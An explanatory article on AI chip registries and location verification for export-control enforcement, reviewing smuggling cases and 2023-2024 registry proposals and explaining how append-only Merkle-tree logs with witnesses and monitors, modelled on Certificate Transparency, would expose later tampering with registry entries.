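# Append-only logs in proposals for AI chip registries and location verification

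## What an AI chip registry is and who keeps its records

An AI chip registry is a record of who holds each AI chip and, usually, where it is. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models in data centers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, H200 and B200. Interest in registries comes mainly from US export controls, which restrict sales of the most powerful American chips to China, though large numbers still get there. Some researchers also want registries for future international agreements on AI, whose members would need to know how much computing power the others have.

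Whoever keeps an AI chip registry's records can usually also edit them. Whether anyone else would notice a change depends on how the keeper stores the entries and who else has a copy.

### Export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first broad rule on advanced chips, released on October 7, 2022. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licenses even for the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, but it dropped that restriction in July. The government later decided to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) says this decision helps Chinese firms in the short term without slowing China's push to build its own chips. BIS announced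 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January of that year.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Exporters do not need the license for buyers headquartered in the United States if they report the transaction.

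The same rule also applies to chips that never move. A data center abroad now needs a license if it rents out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original export. Because the legal duty passes to each new holder, a record that stopped at the first sale would soon be out of date. Recording the owner and address would not be enough either, since a breach may depend on who the data center's customers are.

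### From designer to data center

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer, or fab, usually in Asia, makes it. A server maker such as Super Micro or Lenovo builds it into a machine with several other chips, and the machine may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data center. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but the manufacturing happens outside the United States, which makes it much harder for US law enforcement to detect a diversion or step in. Every sale along the chain also gives smugglers a chance to divert chips.

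Smugglers usually use a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears, the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Other schemes start inside the United States. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. In a Tampa case, the alleged front was a real-estate firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

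BIS finds some smugglers through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad, which it calls end-use checks. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the agency had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

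Records of AI chips are split among several organizations. BIS has its license files, server makers count what they have delivered, and Nvidia keeps some track of its customers' machines. Comparing such records can reveal discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the gap of 50,000 as evidence of possible smuggling, though its low case assumes that none of those chips were diverted. Outsiders without access to such records must infer where chips went from other sources. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, corporate filings and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely routes to Chinese users.

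### How many chips go astray

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 466,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000. Because new chips are far more powerful than old ones, Epoch AI also gives the total in computing power, equivalent to 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

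Epoch AI reached its figure using two methods. First, it added up the export cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or overstated allegations, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. This gave the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s. Second, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both methods use a few of the same press reports.

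Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling goes undetected. The true total would be a quarter larger than the visible one if authorities and reporters detect 80 percent of smuggling, and ten times as large if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also cited six news outlets that had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling.

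Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Guilty pleas since then have disproved that claim, regardless of how much diversion has occurred.

One of them came from Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hao Global had been dormant for years when it began buying. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that the company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000. According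 to The Wire China, one of the orders was a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for 2,400 chips on 300 circuit boards. Hsu paid a $1.5 million deposit two days after another company had wired him exactly that amount.

Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of those 7,032 chips as having reached China. Orders, shipments and arrivals are separate events, and a registry built only from sales reports would have listed the chips under a Texas company with no sign of a problem. A registry that began with the export license would have missed them entirely, because Hsu got the chips inside the United States and exported them without a license.

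### Registry, location verification and log

"Tracking" chips can refer to a registry, location verification or a log. A registry records who holds each chip, identified by serial number, at what address and since what date. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. For example, an inspector might read the serial numbers in the data center, or a trusted server might time the chip's reply to a signal. Each check produces a finding about one chip at one moment. A log stores entries in the order they arrive, and those entries can be registry records, inspection results or anything else.

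Any of the three can exist without the others, but a registry and location verification are more useful together. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes checking locations with timed signals and treats a central chip registry as a separate mechanism to combine with them. A measurement that places a chip near Bangkok gives BIS a lead only if a record lists the chip as belonging in Ohio. Without measurements, a registry contains whatever the holders chose to report.

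The Super Micro case shows how badly a check can go wrong. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large. A week after the charges, a House committee advanced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

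In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also cite a December 2025 recording in which Sun and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. In written testimony to a House committee, policy researcher Gregory Allen described smugglers who had earlier used a similar method, copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines before an inspection.

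If the prosecutors are right, the count of 2,107 was already false when the team recorded it, so no method of storing it would have corrected it.

### A correct entry, changed later

A record can also fail after it has been entered correctly. In a hypothetical case, a government agency keeps a chip registry in an ordinary database. On March 3 a distributor reports that it has delivered 500 chips to Meranti Cloud, a data center company in Malaysia, and a clerk correctly enters the 500 serial numbers with Meranti as the holder.

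In August Meranti sells the 500 chips to a broker, who ships them to Shenzhen. Meranti also bribes one of the agency's database administrators, who replaces "Meranti Cloud" in the March entries with "Kestrel Trading", a company that has since dissolved. In October an inspector prints the list of chips that Meranti should have, flies to Malaysia and finds every one of them, because the 500 are no longer on the list.

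Nothing in the database shows the change, because each field holds only its latest value and the entries are still dated March 3. The agency may keep a history of edits, but the same administrator can alter that and the backups too. The distributor still has an invoice with Meranti's name on it, but it cannot see the registry and has no reason to ask. If the agency had given outsiders a short mathematical fingerprint of its list in March, the altered list would no longer match it. After an honest update, the March entries would still match, because the keeper would record a sale as a new entry without changing the old one.

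The smugglers in the Hao Global case, and allegedly those in the Super Micro case, deceived the people who kept the records instead of bribing them to change the records, because deception was cheaper. Bribery could become worthwhile once BIS uses a registry to decide whom to inspect, since a single edit would then be worth millions of dollars to the right buyer. Under an international agreement, the record keeper might even be the government whose compliance is in doubt, and it could change the records without bribing anyone.

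### Five questions for any registry

The answers to five questions show how far outsiders have to trust a registry's keeper. A proposal may address only some of these questions, and omitting one does not imply a refusal to answer it.

1. **Who writes the entries?** It could be the manufacturer, the exporter, the data center or the chip itself, by means of a signed message. If seller and buyer each report the same transfer, a lie by one of them produces a mismatch, much like the gap in Megaspeed's numbers.

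2. **Who holds copies?** A party that holds a copy of the record, or the power to change it, is a custodian. Ten backups under one administrator amount to a single custodian. A copy with a rival company or another government is a different matter, because the insider would have to reach that one as well.

3. **Can anyone change a past entry unseen?** In an ordinary database the answer is yes. An append-only log is a record to which its keeper can add entries but from which nobody can change or remove one without detection. The common designs rely on published fingerprints and on independent witnesses who countersign them.

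4. **Who outside can check, and how?** A change that outsiders could detect in theory may still go unnoticed if nobody has the access or a reason to look. Chip companies regard their customer lists as trade secrets, so a workable check has to reveal tampering without opening the whole record to competitors.

5. **Is keeping the record a duty or an option?** A voluntary registry will tend to miss the very companies that have something to hide. There are arrangements in between. Under the November 2026 rule an exporter can ship to an American-owned data center in Malaysia without a license, but only if it files the required report; an exporter that would rather not report can apply for a license.

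## How an append-only log exposes changes to a record

The agency could have caught the bribed administrator in the Meranti case by giving outsiders a full copy of its registry every week, but that would have exposed every chip company's customer list and left the outsiders with millions of entries to compare. With an append-only log, outsiders need to keep only a 32-byte fingerprint of the registry's entries. Whenever the keeper publishes a new fingerprint, it has to prove that the new list of entries begins with the old one.

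### Eight entries and one root

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist for SHA-256, since there are more possible inputs than 32-byte strings, but nobody is known to have found one. The proofs below depend on nobody being able to find one.

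If a keeper hashed the whole registry as one file, any edit would change the hash, but a distributor would need the entire file to check a single delivery. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 6962, defines the version described below.

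Suppose the agency's log holds eight transfers, and entry 3 is the delivery of 500 chips to Meranti Cloud on March 3. (A real registry would probably have one entry per chip.) The keeper builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result, which gives H12. It does the same with the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78.
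3. It joins and hashes H12 and H34 to get H1234, and H56 and H78 to get H5678.
4. It joins and hashes H1234 and H5678. The result, R8, is the root.

```
                    R8
             /              \
         H1234              H5678
        /     \            /     \
     H12       H34      H56       H78
    /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The keeper puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. For example, H3 = SHA-256(0 ‖ entry 3) and H34 = SHA-256(1 ‖ H3 ‖ H4), where ‖ means joining end to end. Without the extra byte, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side of the tree takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries split into four and three.

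The root depends on all the entries and their order. Publishing the root commits the agency to the list without revealing it.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To check that its delivery is still in the record, the distributor computes H3 from its own copy of entry 3. The keeper sends it H4, H12 and H5678, which together form an inclusion proof. The distributor combines H3 with H4 to get H34, then H12 with H34 to get H1234, and finally H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the published R8, entry 3 is in the tree. The distributor learns nothing from the proof about who received the other seven shipments, provided that nobody can guess an entry and test the guess against its hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 4,194,304 entries has 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

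A consistency proof compares two versions of the whole list. Suppose an outsider wrote down the root in March, when the log had four entries. That root, R4, is the same as H1234, the hash of the left half of the tree over eight entries. The keeper only needs to send her one more hash, H5678. If she combines R4 with H5678 and gets R8, the root for all eight entries, the first four entries have not changed.

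Most consistency proofs are a little longer, because the old list rarely fills exactly half of the new tree. Going from three entries to eight takes four hashes: H3, H4, H12 and H5678. Combining H12 and H3 reproduces the old root, and combining all four reproduces the new one. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit for a list of n entries at log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, so a log of 4,194,304 entries needs at most 23 hashes.

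### Altering entry three

In August the administrator changes "Meranti Cloud" to "Kestrel Trading" in entry 3. This changes H3, and with it H34, H1234 and the root. The administrator can recompute all four in well under a second. The altered tree is well formed, so someone who saw only this tree would find nothing wrong with it.

But the outsider who kept R4 will ask for a consistency proof. To provide one, the administrator has to find a hash X that gives the new root when combined with R4. She made the new root by combining the altered H1234 with H5678, and the altered H1234 is different from R4. Any X that worked would therefore produce a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash.

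The administrator also cannot deceive an inspector by leaving the tree unchanged and showing a doctored copy of entry 3. The doctored entry has a different hash, and no set of neighboring hashes leads from it to R8 without a collision. Deleting the entry would move all the later ones up by one place and also change the root. The administrator can still add a ninth entry stating that Kestrel now holds the chips, but anyone who reads the log would see it after the original, among the August entries.

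The keeper can correct a mistake or record a sale only by adding an entry, so a valid proof can mislead if the entry it covers is out of date. Valsorda built a public directory of encryption keys on top of a log, and points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that an inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the latest one for its subject. An inspector who wants to know who holds a chip today has to read the whole log or use an index that comes with its own proof. Valsorda expected one design for such an index to be ready for use by the end of 2026.

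### Why a signed root is not enough

So far the outsider has had to trust that R4 came from the agency. To remove this doubt, the agency signs each root, together with the number of entries and the time. It cannot later deny issuing a root that carries its signature.

A dishonest keeper can, however, sign two different roots. From March 3 onward, it could run two logs, showing the distributor one that names Meranti and the inspectors one that names Kestrel. Both would grow properly and pass every check by people who saw only one of them. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes the same trick with website certificates, where a log operator shows one copy to users and another to the people looking for fake certificates. Cryptographers call this a split view. A consistency proof doesn't protect against it, because the proof connects what someone sees now only with what that same person saw earlier (Treitz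 and Künnemann, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, 2026).

A keeper can most easily deceive an inspector who is new to the log. If she first looks at it in October, she has no earlier root to compare it with, so the keeper could show her a version made the day before.

People can detect a split view by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove the keeper's misconduct to anyone, whether or not they trust the person who found them. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange roots, which they called gossip, but they left the method to a later document. Gossip works only if people have a channel that the keeper does not control and they use it. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes the outside help that existing systems need, whether gossip or a trusted public bulletin board, as costly and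 not always available. In its alternative, users mostly send signed fingerprints to their existing contacts through the keeper's own service, and occasionally meet directly. This design is not ready for deployment, partly because it assumes that all users are always online. Chip sellers and buyers could print the latest root on the invoices they already exchange.

### Witnesses and monitors

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. It stores only that one root for each log, so running one takes few resources. Outsiders reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

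Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and a chip registry could use the same rule. If all three witnesses signed the March root, an honest one will refuse to sign the altered tree in August, because no valid consistency proof exists. The administrator would have to corrupt two of them to get the altered tree accepted.

A keeper that plans the fraud before March 3 needs less help. It can get two signatures for each version by sending the Meranti version to one witness and the Kestrel version to another, and bribing only the third to sign both. If a root needs k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both versions for the fraud to work. Requiring four signatures out of five raises that number to three, but two offline witnesses would then delay every new root. With three out of ten, the formula gives a negative number, so the keeper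 could show two versions without corrupting anyone. Valsorda says monitors must then periodically get signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, so that those eight always include at least one of any client's three.

The witnesses also have to be independent of the keeper. In Valsorda's demonstration, his own organization, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, so it could use that witness instead of bribing one. An agency that kept a chip registry should not be able to count its own witness toward the total.

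There are still few public witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that different custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines that check and sign roots. But a single team at Google, TrustFabric, backs the network, and according to transparency.dev, that team is still preparing its production witness.

Monitors, unlike witnesses, check the contents of the entries. A monitor downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree, compares the result with the signed root and looks for entries that should not be there. In a chip registry, a distributor could look for deliveries that it never made, and Nvidia could look for serial numbers listed under two holders at once. Valsorda calls logs useless without monitoring. A keeper can hide recent entries from a monitor by sending it an old root, so monitors should check the dates on the witnesses' signatures.

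### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the right server. Hundreds of organizations, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates. If one of them makes a mistake or breaks the rules, an impostor may get a certificate for someone else's site and intercept its visitors' traffic. Before these logs, the site's owner might never have found out.

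An authority now submits each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its tree within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. The authority usually puts these timestamps in the finished certificate. Site owners, or monitoring services they use, watch the logs for certificates nobody requested. Treitz and Künnemann cite the case against Symantec, a certificate authority, as a success because the logs contained several of its improper certificates.

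Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo run the Certificate Transparency logs that hold most certificates, according to Ristić's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (2025). Some of them, including Let's Encrypt, also issue certificates. Anyone can run a monitor, but browser makers decide which logs their browsers accept. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* provides for continuous checks, including whether logs are append-only and show everyone the same contents. Apple also forbids logs from showing conflicting views and requires them to be available 99 percent of the time. In 2020 Apple retired a DigiCert log after DigiCert announced that someone might have compromised its signing key.

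The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to have timestamps from two different logs, and a longer-lived one to have timestamps from three. At least two of the logs must be run by different operators. Chrome rejects certificates without the required timestamps, but it stops enforcing the rule if its list of approved logs is 70 days old. Safari, Edge and Brave also enforce Certificate Transparency. Firefox began doing so in 2025, on desktop in February and on Android in November.

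Browsers rarely check that a certificate is in a log. Treitz and Künnemann found no documentation that any major browser verifies inclusion proofs itself. Doing so would take time and reveal to the log's operator which sites a user visits. The Mozilla engineer Keeler (2025) says in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that Firefox just treats the timestamps as extra signatures. She largely agreed with a former colleague's criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice.

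A log operator can therefore sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. In a formal analysis, Treitz and Künnemann conclude that basic Certificate Transparency needs an honest log, even with gossip. If everyone compares roots and the certificate is missing from all of them, the roots still agree. Google removes the need for an honest log by collecting timestamps from some Chrome users who have opted in and checking that the logs contain the certificates. A chip registry could avoid the problem by adding each transfer to the tree first and returning an inclusion proof as the receipt.

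The original design for Certificate Transparency logs had become expensive to run by 2025. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in one day than existed in total in 2013, and that the yearly cloud bill for its older logs was approaching seven figures. Several important logs had also missed their deadlines for adding certificates. Let's Encrypt has since closed its older logs and now runs only "static" ones, which store the tree as fixed files that ordinary web storage can deliver cheaply. Static logs also add a certificate before returning the timestamp. Tuscolo, the first static log, costs about $10,000 a year, according to Ristić.

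*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), published as RFC 9162, officially replaced RFC 6962, but browsers still follow the older specification (MDN, *Certificate Transparency*). *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, may bring a more radical change by making the public log part of the certificate itself.

Many certificate logs hold more than two billion entries each. A registry of four million chips that each changed hands ten times would have 40 million entries, so size should not be an obstacle. Availability could be a bigger concern. Ristić warns that certificate authorities cannot issue certificates if too few logs are working. A country that required a log receipt for every chip shipment would risk having shipments stuck at its ports for the same reason.

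### Who must collude to rewrite history

A record is better protected when more parties would have to conspire to change it undetected. The table assumes an inspector who arrives in October with no earlier root and checks only signatures. It includes a permissioned blockchain, in which a fixed group of known organizations each hold a full copy of the record and vote on what to add. In this example, seven of the ten members must approve each addition.

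| Type of record | Needed to change the March entry in August | Needed to run two versions from March on |
|---|---|---|
| Audited database | The administrator, plus the auditor if the auditor kept a copy | The administrator |
| Signed log | The keeper | The keeper |
| Log with witnesses, two of three | The keeper and two witnesses | The keeper and one witness |
| Permissioned blockchain, seven of ten | Seven members | Four members |

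A signed log seems no better than a database in this case only because the inspector has no earlier root. Anyone who had saved one could prove that the log's keeper had changed the record, while a distributor with an old invoice can only contradict the database. To change a signed log, the administrator would also need the agency's signing key, which another employee may hold.

The blockchain's advantage comes from the number of members who must approve an entry. The formula for witnesses applies here too (2 × 7 − 10 = 4), so cheating would take at least four dishonest members. In a log with a seven-of-ten rule, it would take at least four dishonest witnesses plus the keeper. The blockchain's members can refuse an entry, whereas a log's keeper alone decides what to add, so a blockchain could suit governments that do not trust one another to keep a chip registry. But each member also holds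 a copy of every entry, which chip companies would dislike unless the entries were encrypted. A log's witnesses need to see only roots and proofs, and the keeper could log fingerprints instead of readable entries, much as one proposal would have the chipmaker TSMC publish a commitment to its chip records.

In either design the members or witnesses must be truly independent. Ten ministries of one government may all follow the same order.

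### False entries and missing chips

A log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Logging Super Micro's server count, for instance, would not have exposed the alleged dummy servers, but it would have stopped anyone from quietly replacing the count later. Laurie and colleagues say that certificate logs do not detect bad certificates either and depend on site owners to look for them. Ristić reports that from February 2024 to August 2025, an authority named Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses.

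A log also cannot reveal chips that nobody entered. Its proofs cover only the entries in the tree, so a missing shipment leaves no gap. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers reject certificates without timestamps, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor. Since June 15, 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required certificate authorities to log the preliminary version of every certificate before issuing the final one.

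A government could similarly require sellers to log every transfer before delivery. But an ordinary AI chip works just as well when it is missing from the registry, so a smuggler who skips the log loses nothing unless an inspector or a check on the chip itself detects the omission.

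## Chip registry proposals of 2023 and 2024

Many of the chip registry designs that researchers still cite date from 2023 and 2024. Some of their designers wanted to catch smugglers, while others wanted governments to know who could train a powerful AI model. Several worked out how to check the records against actual chips, but they gave much less thought to the possibility that a record keeper might change an old entry.

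### Registries that support rules on AI training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to enforce rules on training large AI models, and for countries to check each other's compliance with future agreements. (Chinchilla is one of DeepMind's language models.) AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and an inspector would later compare the snapshots with the developer's declared training run.

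A developer could get around this by training on chips that the inspector did not know about. Shavit therefore added a directory of chip owners, which would exempt individuals. It would record each chip's chain of custody and change whenever someone resold a chip or a chip broke. Inspectors would test the directory by asking to see a random sample of the chips in it.

The directory has to be complete as well as accurate for inspectors to detect forbidden training. If it lists only 20,000 of a company's 30,000 chips, inspectors could approve every snapshot from those 20,000 while the other 10,000 train a forbidden model.

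An essay in the magazine Asterisk builds on Shavit's work and describes the registry more concretely. Its author, who worked at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and that manufacturers already mark the chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. The registry would list each chip's number and owner, be updated whenever the owner changed, and track damaged and retired chips. The essay compares this with existing registries of cars, company shares and nuclear material.

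The author thinks a government agency would be the most plausible keeper of the registry, but suggests an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog as alternatives. An industry association would answer to the companies whose sales it recorded, and a government might want to hide its own chips from other countries. The essay does not compare these conflicts of interest. It also does not specify whether the seller or the buyer would report a sale, and it does not propose inspections to confirm that the listed owners still have their chips.

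Developers would probably have to declare large training runs to the same body that kept the registry. That body would then know both who owned the chips and what the owners planned to do with them, so a bribed employee could do more damage.

### Registries for catching smugglers

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald pointed out that BIS had no reliable list of where exported chips should be, so its inspectors could not tell whether any were missing. They asked the agency to pilot a central registry of exported AI chips. Exporters would supply the first entries under a license that BIS would normally approve, much as they already file reports on some high-performance computers. BIS would require another report whenever someone resold, destroyed or lost a chip. As in the Asterisk essay, it is unclear whether the buyer or the seller would report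 a resale.

Every two weeks BIS would draw chip numbers at random from the registry and give the owners short notice of an inspection. Fist and Grunewald consider visits to data centers the best form of inspection, but to save money they suggest that owners mail the chips to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would look for tampering with a high-resolution camera, read the chip's number with a plug-in scanner, and check the package receipts to see where the parcel came from. They would return the chip within a day or two.

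The scanner would make it harder to cheat by swapping stickers, a tactic prosecutors allege was used in the Super Micro case. The deadline matters as much and must be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China or Russia. If a chip failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, check the owner's premises or temporarily bar the owner from buying more chips.

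The program would not try to find every smuggled chip. Fist and Grunewald wanted 90 percent confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips, roughly enough for a large AI training cluster, from a worldwide stock of one million exported chips. If they had, each randomly drawn chip would have a 1 percent chance of being one of the missing ones. The chance that n inspections would all miss is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 10 percent at n = 229. For a stock of S chips, N smuggled chips and a required confidence p, the formula is:

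n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips, to have this confidence for every six-month period. With ten million exported chips, it would need about 5,000.

Inspections would usually miss smaller losses. By the same formula, 229 inspections would have only an 11 percent chance of selecting at least one of the 500 chips that Meranti Cloud sold to its broker. Yet Fist and Grunewald hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 500 chips, BIS would need about 4,600 inspections every six months.

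BIS could afford the inspections. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a full program with 500 inspections would cost $10.9 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff, who could handle up to 30,000 inspections. Each inspection adds about $200, so the extra inspections needed to detect 500 missing chips instead of 10,000 would raise the annual cost to about $12.7 million. A pilot could cost less than $1 million if BIS used some of its existing inspection capacity.

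The bigger gap is that the list begins with exports, so it would miss chips bought inside the United States, as Hsu's were.

Deric Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes closing this gap by having companies register each high-end chip with BIS when they make it and report later transfers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so BIS could enforce registration at manufacture by working with only two or three American companies.

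Requiring companies to report transfers abroad would be much harder. The United States already requires American organizations to report some transfers, such as those of military technology, but it has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. Convergence Analysis suggested expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including future AI chips. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to object strongly.

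Without those foreign reports, however, the registry would miss the onward sales that smugglers make through shell companies.

### A ledger across borders

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) included an international chip registry among a dozen possible policies. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. Factories, testing companies and cloud providers could help confirm the chain of custody. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which of the dozen policies were desirable, and they called many of them sketches.

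The paper does not specify who would keep the ledger. It mentions only transfers, so it is unclear what would happen to the entries for chips that broke or went out of use.

Manufacturers would add a physical identifier to each chip during production. The Asterisk essay treats the existing numbers as a good starting point, but Sastry and colleagues say nobody has settled how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. One possibility is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by its tiny, random manufacturing variations. Copying those variations onto another chip would be much harder than moving a sticker.

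A factory could also make unreported chips, or "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely because advanced chips are difficult to make. As a safeguard, inspectors could install measuring devices on the production equipment or look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. These checks could expose unregistered chips, which an append-only log cannot do. If a factory had processed enough material for 100,000 chips and the ledger showed 80,000, the factory would have to explain the difference.

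### What inspections miss when the record changes

All of these checks compare a record with the physical world, so they test whether the current entry is true but not whether it has been changed since it was first made.

Random sampling could still expose the bribed administrator's false entry in the Meranti case. Under the CNAS design, BIS would sample chips rather than companies. If it drew one of the 500, it would send a notice to Kestrel Trading, the dissolved company that the administrator had entered as the holder. If BIS got no reply, it might question the distributor, whose invoice names Meranti.

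The administrator would do better to mark the chips as destroyed, because BIS would then stop selecting them for inspection. Suppose smugglers took 10,000 of the one million chips and she marked 9,000 of those as destroyed. The chance that 229 inspections would find any of the remaining 1,000 is about 21 percent, down from 90 percent. If she marked all 10,000, the chance would be zero, no matter how many chips BIS inspected.

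An owner could do the same without a bribe by reporting that the chips had failed. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 percent of AI chips in data centers fail each year, or 50,000 in a stock of one million, so even 10,000 false reports might not stand out. They do not say what proof of destruction BIS should demand. BIS could ask owners to hand in the broken chips.

An append-only log would keep a dated record of the owner's lie, which BIS could later use as evidence. The log would be more useful against the administrator, who would have to add 10,000 new entries blaming the loss of the chips on fire or failure. A monitor such as Nvidia might then ask why so few of the customers whose chips were reported lost had requested replacements.

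Fist and Grunewald do not discuss how BIS should protect old entries from its own staff, or whether anyone else should hold a copy. The Asterisk essay and Shavit's account of the directory do not cover this either. Sastry and colleagues describe audits meant to catch companies that divert chips, but their registry passage does not mention checks on the ledger's keeper. If an administrator had altered the ledger, auditors could hold Kestrel liable for Meranti's sale. None of these authors argues against an append-only log, and any of their registries could use one without requiring companies to report more.

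Some of these proposals use techniques that would suit a registry, but for other purposes. Shavit relies on cryptography to secure the records of what chips have computed, but not the records of who owns them. Sastry and colleagues mention cryptographic escrow, which other researchers had proposed for nuclear negotiations with North Korea. North Korea would commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites at the outset but reveal the sites in stages, so it could keep them secret for a time without being able to change the list. A registry's keeper could commit to its entries in much the same way, but Sastry and colleagues present escrow as a way to protect secrets and do not connect it with the chip registry.

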